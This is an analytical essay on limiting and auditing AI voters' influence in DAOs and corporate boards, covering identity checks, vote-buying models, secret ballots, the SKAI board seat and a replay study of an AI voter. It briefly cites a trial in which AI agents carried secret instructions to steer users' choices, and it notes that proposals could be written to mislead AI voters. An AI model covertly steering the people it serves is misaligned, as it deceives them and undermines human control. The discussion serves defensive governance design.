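Each further vote costs $c$ and raises A's chance of winning by at most $c$, so nobody gains by casting it. If $c$ is 0.1, a lead of five votes makes victory certain, while a result of 51 to 49 gives the majority a 70% chance. As the number of independent voters grows, close results become rare, so the majority's chance of winning approaches 100%.

However, $c$ depends on the stakes. If an account takes $5 of effort to open, $c$ is 0.1 for a member who would gain $50 but 0.000005 for an AI operator who would gain $1 million. To give this operator no reason to split, a rule must require a lead of 100,000 votes before victory is certain. In an assembly of 100, such a rule is practically the same as the coin toss.

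To resist groups that share the cost of extra accounts, Wagman and Conitzer have to make the rule much less responsive to votes. With $c = 0.1$, a majority of 60 to 40 would win only about 54% of the time, instead of always. If each voter supports A with a probability between one third and two thirds, the rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in very large electorates. Charging for accounts may discourage casual cheating, but it can't replace identity checks when one party has far more at stake than everyone else. The quotas that tolerate some fake voters don't solve this either, since they work only while fakes stay below a known share.

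### Who owns an account and who chooses its vote

An organisation can check that each account belongs to a different person, require AI agents to register, or identify the people and companies that operate them. Enforcing a limit meant to preserve human control requires evidence that people choose the votes, which none of these checks provides directly.

Proof of personhood is meant to give each person exactly one account. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes digital credentials that let people show a website they are human without revealing who they are. Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019 with the aim of "one person, one vote", shows what such a check can miss.

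Every one to three weeks, all Idena users had to log in at the same moment and solve six picture puzzles within two minutes, so even exceptionally quick users could keep only two or three accounts. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that bots failed to create fake accounts between August 2019 and May 2022. AI models have since improved so much that the same puzzles might no longer keep them out. To make buyers distrust sellers, Idena also locked up a fifth of each account's earnings, which the original owner could withdraw even after selling the account.

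Instead, people rented out their accounts to operators whom Ohlhaver and colleagues call "puppeteers". The operators paid them to solve the puzzles regularly and hand over their secret keys. Even though an account earned only about $2 to $14 every few weeks, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of all accounts by May 2022, and three of them controlled about 19%. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, which makes this admission of failure more credible. Some of the pools were cooperative. The main attraction was the reward money, so an organisation that pays its voters nothing might have less trouble. Still, an electorate like this one could report an AI share of zero while a few operators, or their software, controlled a large part of the votes.

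Registering an AI agent establishes who is responsible for it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to a responsible human, from delegation, which lets the agent do certain things for a limited time. In its example, Alice owns an agent and authorises it to trade up to $50,000 between two dates. She could likewise authorise it to vote on small grants until the end of the year. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that permissions should shrink whenever one agent passes authority to another. Under this rule, an agent allowed to vote only on grants could not create a helper that votes on the treasury.

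A registry can refuse agents that lack a credential. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which agents created outside the official channels have no credential and other participants refuse to deal with them. But an agent that votes with a person's credential would look like that person. Operators also have a reason not to register their agents, because registered votes fall under the AI cap. Registration therefore works best alongside proof of personhood and a penalty for AI agents that use human accounts. An account with neither an agent credential nor proof of personhood then can't vote.

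For a party limit, legal identification is the most useful of the three because it counts operators instead of agents. Under the scheme in *How to Count AIs*, outsiders can verify who authorised an action without settling whether "the same" AI agent still exists after an update or a restart. An organisation could then add up the votes that one legal entity authorised. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that checks each transaction against a total limit before issuing a single-use permission for it, and a voting system could enforce a party cap in the same way. However, this check removes members' anonymity, and a firm could still evade the cap by acting through several companies or paying individuals to act for it.

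A voting system could require members to sign each ballot that their AI agent prepares, instead of accepting a general permission to vote. This would tie each ballot more closely to a human decision. *Provable Authority* describes a similar rule in Google's protocol for payments by AI agents, in which the user's signed authorisation covers the contents of one specific transaction.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
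|---|---|---|
| Proof of personhood | A distinct person obtained the account | Whether that person still controls it |
| Registration of AI agents | Who is responsible for a registered agent | Which agents never registered |
| Legal identification | Which person or company authorised the votes | Who gives that person or company orders |
| Signature on each ballot | The key holder approved this particular vote | Whether a person thought about it |

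Even a genuine signature may not reflect a human choice. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that its system would record an approval given without evaluation and attribute it to the person who signed. That is enough for legal purposes, because the law holds people to what they sign, but it does little to keep humans in control. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. The figure doesn't show how often they would have chosen it anyway. The same work suggests measuring how often people reject flawed proposals planted among an agent's recommendations, and an organisation could try this with ballots that don't count.

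If the aim is human control, a designer could reasonably require signatures only for important votes, because people who have to sign 50 ballots a week will probably stop reading them.

### Paying only decisive voters

A bought vote can pass all of these checks. The voter is a real person with one account, a known name and a valid signature, but the buyer decides how that person votes.

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that bribing a majority need not cost more than bribing one person, and can cost almost nothing. In its example, three neighbours jointly own a green area that a developer wants to buy cheaply and build on. The sale needs two of the three votes. Each neighbour would lose $1,000 if it went through, so without bribes all three would vote no.

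The developer promises each neighbour $1 for a yes vote, plus $1,000 if that vote is decisive. The table gives one neighbour's gain or loss, depending on how the other two vote.

| The other two votes | If this neighbour votes no | If this neighbour votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | $0 | +$1 |
| One yes, one no | $0 | +$1 (loses $1,000, receives $1,001) |
| Both yes | −$1,000 | −$999 |

Voting yes is better by $1 in every row, so all three neighbours vote yes and the sale passes. No single vote was decisive, so the developer owes each neighbour only $1. She has imposed losses of $3,000 for $3, and this would be worthwhile even if the land were worth only $4 more to her than she paid for it. A single owner with the same preferences would not have accepted less than $1,000.

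The voters can't escape this equilibrium by talking to one another, as they could with the bad equilibria described earlier, because there is no good equilibrium for them to agree on. Even if the neighbours all promised to vote no, each would still gain $1 by breaking the promise.

Dal Bó extends the result to committees of any size and to any quota short of unanimity. In an assembly of 100 that needs 51 votes, a buyer needs only 52 voters to accept such offers, because then none of them is decisive. Under unanimity, every voter is decisive when a proposal passes, so the developer would have to pay all three neighbours in full.

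For the scheme to work, the buyer must be able to see how everyone voted, because otherwise she can't tell whose vote was decisive. The voters must also believe that she would pay the $1,000, even though she expects never to owe it. Dal Bó suggests that a large company that deals with many committees over the years could build a reputation for keeping its promises. The voters don't have to commit to anything. Both conditions may be easier to meet in a DAO, where ballots are usually public and software can make payments automatically. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) applies the theory to DAOs and warns that vote buying can defeat quadratic voting even when identity checks are secure.

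A rival buyer would also stop the first buyer from getting votes for almost nothing, though Dal Bó notes that even a small cost of entering the contest may be enough to keep rivals out. He suggests his result may explain why some US interest groups seem to receive benefits worth thousands of times what they spend on politics. This is indirect evidence at best, because those groups may have asked for things that politicians already wanted to give them.

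Votes can sometimes be bought cheaply with simpler promises. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) studies a buyer who pays for each yes vote, however the others vote. Each of three members has a private loss $v$, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer wants to be certain of winning even if the members settle on the equilibrium that is worst for her.

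If she pays only two members, each is decisive whenever the other votes yes. She has to offer each the largest possible loss, for a total of 2. If she pays all three an amount $b$, a member votes yes when $b$ exceeds $v$ times the chance of being decisive. Suppose members vote yes when their loss is below some cutoff $v$. The chance that exactly one of the other two does so is $2v(1-v)$, so a member right at the cutoff must satisfy

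$$b = 2v^2(1-v)$$

The right-hand side is at most 8/27, which it reaches at $v = 2/3$. If the buyer pays slightly more than 8/27 for each vote, no cutoff works and everyone votes yes. Buying three votes therefore costs about 8/9, less than half the price of two, because the additional vote makes each of the others less likely to matter.

Spreading votes widely, which a party limit is meant to achieve, may make them cheaper to buy. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, points out that small holders have little influence on the result and little to lose from a bad one. But when a few holders have most of the votes, a buyer needs to bribe only those few.

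None of these models was built for AI voters, but their results depend only on payoffs, so they apply to any voter that responds to payoffs. Many people would refuse $1 to vote for something they oppose, but an AI voter that pursues every small gain would accept it unless its operator has told it to refuse all payments. In that case, a buyer could approach the operator instead. An operator with two of the three votes decides the outcome alone, so the developer would have to cover the operator's full loss, which may be small if the operator votes on behalf of others. *SoK* notes that bribing delegates could be much cheaper than bribing the token holders they represent.

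### Secret ballots and other defences

If votes are secret, the developer can no longer reward decisive votes. She can still promise money to certain neighbours if the sale goes through, but Dal Bó proves that she must then fully compensate two of the three, which costs about $2,000 instead of $3. With 101 voters who would each lose $1,000, the price is about $51,000. Secrecy also prevents the simpler purchases that Louis-Sidois and Musolff describe, because the buyer can't confirm that she got the votes she paid for.

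Secrecy makes vote buying more expensive but not impossible. A developer who gains $2,500 from the sale would still pay $2,000 and cause $3,000 in losses. If the organisation publishes the totals, she could also tie payments to the margin of victory. Dal Bó thinks such offers are less reliable, because they would be complicated, would have to be public, and might fail if some voters chose at random. Secrecy also fails if voters can prove how they voted. AI voters may be a particular problem, because an operator can usually read its agent's records and show them to a buyer.

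Public votes have an advantage when voters represent others. Suppose the three committee members are delegates, and each would also lose something worth $r$, such as future business, if seen voting for the sale. The developer can pay all three for this loss alone, because none of them is decisive, or pay two of them for everything they lose. The cheaper option costs

$$\min\{3r,\ 2(1000+r)\}$$

In the secret version of Dal Bó's model, the people the committee represents can't tell which members voted for the sale, so they replace all three if it passes. The price is therefore $2(1000+r)$. If $r$ is $100, buying the committee costs $300 with public votes and $2,200 with secret ones. Once $r$ reaches $2,000, the price is the same either way, but public votes let people replace only the members who voted for the sale.

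On this reasoning, members who cast their own votes should do so in secret, while delegates should vote in public if members watch them closely and can easily replace them. An AI delegate that thousands of members chose once and then forgot has a low $r$, so publishing its votes may help vote buyers more than members.

Changing the quota can also protect a committee. In another version of the model, members learn of the developer's offers and then vote secretly on whether to require unanimity for the sale. If any one member can impose unanimity, the developer has to compensate all three, which costs her $3,000. If all three must agree to impose it, she can prevent that by paying one of them about $1,000. But letting any member impose unanimity gives everyone a veto, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

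## Checking the limit in a running vote

Every defence against hidden accounts and bought votes has gaps, and the electorate keeps changing after the designer has written the rule. An organisation therefore needs to check its own records to see who actually decides its votes. It can do this in five steps:

1. Group the accounts by party, using evidence about who controls them.
2. Recalculate each party's influence from the votes cast, not from all the votes that exist.
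3. Reverse one party's votes in each past result and count how many results change. Then do the same for all AI votes together.
4. Estimate how alike the AI voters vote, allowing for the agreement that chance would produce.
5. Repeat the audit regularly and compare the results.

The grouping comes first because a mistake there distorts every later figure.

### A record of ten votes

Suppose a DAO has 80 people with one vote each and four AI accounts, A to D, with five votes each. Its rules allow AI voters together at most 20% of the total weight and any single party at most 10%. A proposal passes if it gets more votes for than against. The table gives an invented record of votes on ten proposals, in which A, B and C always voted the same way.

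| Vote | People (for–against) | A, B and C | D | Total | Result | Changes if A, B and C reverse | Changes if all AI votes reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31–6 | For | For | 51–6 | Passed | No | No |
| 2 | 18–16 | For | For | 38–16 | Passed | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 12–20 | For | For | 32–20 | Passed | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 9–25 | Against | Against | 9–45 | Failed | No | Yes |
| 5 | 27–5 | For | Against | 42–10 | Passed | No | No |
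| 6 | 14–17 | For | For | 34–17 | Passed | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 20–13 | Against | For | 25–28 | Failed | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 26–4 | For | For | 46–4 | Passed | No | No |
| 9 | 4–28 | Against | Against | 4–48 | Failed | No | No |
| 10 | 11–15 | For | For | 31–15 | Passed | Yes | Yes |

Identical ballots are a reason to investigate A, B and C, but they don't prove common control. Three independent voters who each say yes 70% of the time would match on all ten votes about one time in 21,000. If each says yes 95% of the time, they would match about one time in five. Grouping accounts only because they vote alike would make the fourth step circular. Better evidence would be a shared signing key, a common source of tokens or an entry in a register of operators. Suppose the tokens in A, B and C came from one wallet, and its owner admits to running all three accounts. That operator holds 15% of the weight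 and breaks the party limit, although each account alone is well below it.

On average, 32 of the 80 people voted, so the operator cast 29% of the votes and the AI voters together cast 38%. If 32 people and D each vote by flipping a fair coin, the operator decides the outcome 96% of the time. If every number of human supporters is equally likely, the operator decides it 45% of the time.

Reversing the operator's votes changes five of the ten results. Reversing A's votes alone changes only vote 7, and reversing D's alone changes none, so an audit that treated each account as a separate party would have missed the problem. Because ten votes are a small sample, the operator's long-run rate could be from about 19% to 81%. That is enough to reject the coin-flip estimate, but the operator could still be deciding a quarter of votes or three quarters.

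The auditor can measure what the AI voters did change, rather than what they could have changed, by removing their votes instead of reversing them. Removing them changes four results (votes 3, 6, 7 and 10), because in each the AI voters defeated the majority of the people who voted. Both counts assume that everyone else would have voted the same way, and neither includes proposals that members never made because they expected the operator to defeat them. The record also shows the make-up of the smallest winning groups, one of the metrics that Moon and Boudreaux propose. In vote 10, the four AI accounts needed the support of only four people.

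The operator and D agreed on eight of the ten votes. Each supported seven proposals. Two unrelated voters who each supported seven would agree on 5.8 votes on average, and on eight or more about 18% of the time. The correlation between the operator and D is 0.52, but with only ten votes, that could be chance. With 100 votes in the same proportions, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. An organisation that doesn't want to wait for 100 real votes could ask its AI voters to vote on trial proposals that don't count.

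Between the first five votes and the last five, the number of results the operator could have changed rose from two to three, too small a difference to mean anything. But average human turnout fell from 34 to 30, which raised the operator's share of the votes cast from 28% to 30%. An auditor can calculate this share exactly for every vote, so it gives earlier warning than a count of the results the operator could have changed. Audits also need to be fairly frequent, since AI agents came to dominate Event Horizon's pool within two weeks.

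### SKAI's vote on the Samruk-Kazyna board

An outsider can carry out only part of this audit on SKAI, the AI system on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna. KASE's stock exchange notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025) shows that the board had six members just before SKAI joined on 26 September 2025. Since then it has had seven or eight. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight after April 2026: SKAI, four independent directors, the prime minister as chair, a presidential assistant and the fund's chief executive. The four independent directors are all people, so the fund does not count SKAI among them, although it introduced SKAI as an "independent" member. The membership may have changed again, because the fund got a new head at the start of December (Kemelova, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, 2026).

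The board decides by simple majority, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. Under the company law in the legal database Adilet, each director has one vote, and a decision normally needs a majority of those attending. A company's charter may let the chair break ties. These rules are enough to calculate how often SKAI's vote would decide the outcome under different assumptions about the other members.

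| Members voting | Others flip fair coins | Every number of supporters equally likely | Each of the others says yes 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 31% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Eight | 27% | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| Eight, and the chair breaks ties | 23% | 11% | 0.2% |

The last column is probably closest to the truth. In January 2026 the fund's head of digitalisation said that SKAI and the other members had voted in favour on practically all questions, according to BAQ.KZ. This statement is the closest thing to a public voting record. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held between its election and the end of 2025. Each meeting had three to seven questions, so SKAI cast between 18 and 42 votes. An eighth director joined in December but missed all three remaining meetings, so no question can have received more than seven votes. If all seven were in favour, reversing SKAI's vote would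 leave a majority of six to one.

SKAI may therefore never have been decisive. But even if it had cast 30 votes without being decisive, the long-run rate at which its vote decides the outcome could still be as high as about 10%. To estimate this rate better, an outsider would need the tally for each question, especially any on which the directors disagreed.

Those tallies would also show whether the legal doubt about SKAI's seat affects any decision. According to TASS, the financial regulator's objection to an AI director applies whether or not the state owns the company. If SKAI's vote were invalid, a 6–1 decision would still stand, but a 4–3 decision with SKAI in favour would become a tie.

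SKAI may also influence the board without being decisive. It gives the board an opinion on every question, and if a director follows that opinion, a tally of the votes won't show SKAI's influence. At its first meeting it also reported on the fund's purchases from domestic producers, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). But its training material includes the board's decisions since 2008, so its opinions may partly repeat what the board would have decided anyway. Measuring SKAI's influence would require knowing how directors meant to vote before they read its opinion.

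Grouping SKAI with a party is harder still, because the ministry that owns the underlying model is one of several bodies involved in the system. Marabai reports in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that Kai-Fu Lee, who heads the company 01.ai, was a partner in creating the model. Samruk-Kazyna says the system runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's portfolio companies. The government is the fund's sole shareholder and elects the board. None of this establishes who writes SKAI's instructions or who can change them before a meeting.

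The answer could matter more than one would expect from SKAI's single vote. The four independent directors are a majority of the seven people on the board, but SKAI's seat makes them only half of the eight members, so they need another vote to pass anything. Suppose the chair, the presidential assistant and the chief executive always vote together, and each independent director votes for or against at random, with equal probability. The table gives the probability that this bloc of three decides the outcome if the chair has no casting vote.

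| Board | Bloc decides |
|---|---|
| Seven people, without SKAI | 88% |
| Eight members, SKAI flips a coin too | 78% |
| Eight members, SKAI always votes with the bloc | 94% |

If SKAI always votes with the bloc and the chair can break ties, the bloc decides everything. SKAI's seat could weaken the officials' control or make it complete, depending on who controls SKAI's vote. This may make little practical difference, though, because the government can already replace any director.

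### Agreement with past results

SKAI's record shows that a voter can agree with nearly every outcome without having decided any of them. That also applies to a much larger experiment. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) built an AI voter and ran it on 3,382 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Arbitrum. For each proposal, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) chose one of the options based on the text, the forum discussion, the running vote and market data. Its choice matched the outcome in 92.5% of cases. Human voters who had voted at least five times were on the winning side 76.6% of the time on average.

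Most of these outcomes were easy to predict. The winning option had 94% of the voting power on average, and in half of the votes it had 99% or more. Only 156 proposals were contested, meaning the winning option had 60% or less, and the AI voter matched the outcome on 54.2% of them.

Capponi and colleagues do not report how many of the proposals passed, so the 92.5% is hard to judge. If 95% had passed, a program that always voted yes would have matched 95% of the outcomes. Their breakdown by type of proposal suggests that the AI voter did best where a yes vote was the obvious guess.

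| Type of proposal | Number | Human voters matched the outcome | AI voter matched the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, calls for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Yes or no, does not call for a change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Several options, calls for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, does not call for a change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

The human figure of 76.6% is an average over voters, while the AI voter's 92.5% is an average over proposals. Weighting the human figures in the table by the number of proposals raises the human average to 88% and reduces the AI voter's lead from 16 percentage points to about 4.

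When Capponi and colleagues withheld the discussion and the tallies, the AI voter still matched 91.7% of the outcomes, so it was not simply copying the running count. Some results may have been in its training data, however, since DAO votes are public.

Depending on the type of proposal, the DAOs' token prices rose after 32% to 52% of the decisions that the AI voter endorsed, and after 46% to 48% of those the DAOs actually made. The two sets of decisions were mostly the same, so one would expect similar figures, and they are weak evidence of whose judgement was better.

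None of this measures influence, because the AI voter cast no votes. Agreement with outcomes wouldn't measure it either, since a dictator who decides every vote and a voter who decides none but always copies the winning side both agree with every outcome. In the invented record, the operator was on the winning side in all ten votes and could have changed the result of five. To measure an AI voter's influence, an auditor needs its voting weight and the margin of each vote.

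A replay also cannot show how an AI voter would behave once its vote counted. These past proposals were written to persuade people. If AI votes counted, some proposers would write to sway the model instead, as Hall did with his own delegate. Other voters might also respond to the AI votes, whereas the votes in a replay are fixed. Capponi and colleagues list adversarial tests as future work. An organisation could run its own before admitting an AI voter, by rewriting past proposals to mislead it and counting how many of its votes change.

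### Concentration among human voters

On the contested proposals, the AI voter's choice had the support of 67% of the people who voted but only 45% of the voting power. This suggests that large holders often outvoted a majority of voters when a decision was close. A quarter of all the proposals had ten or fewer voters.

Other researchers have found the same concentration of voting power in DAOs. Cong and colleagues found that the top tenth of voters held 76.2% of the voting power. Messias and colleagues found that three to five voters could settle most votes in Compound, a lending platform, and Uniswap, an exchange. Such an organisation could meet any limit on AI voters and still leave its decisions to a handful of people.

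A strict limit on AI voters can concentrate power. Suppose four people hold 60% of the tokens, AI voters hold 10% and small holders have the rest. If the organisation bans AI voters, the four people's share of the remaining votes rises to 67%. An auditor who reversed only AI votes would find no AI influence after the ban, so the auditor should run the same test on every large human holder. If one person could have changed 40% of the results and the largest AI operator 5%, a party limit would disperse power more than lowering the AI share would.

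AI delegates might dilute the large holders' power by casting votes that would otherwise go unused. If four people cast 60 of 100 votes, and AI delegates then cast 50 more for 50 members who had never voted, the four people's share falls to 40%. But if all 50 delegates follow the same model's judgement, they form a new bloc of 50 votes, almost as large as the four people's 60.
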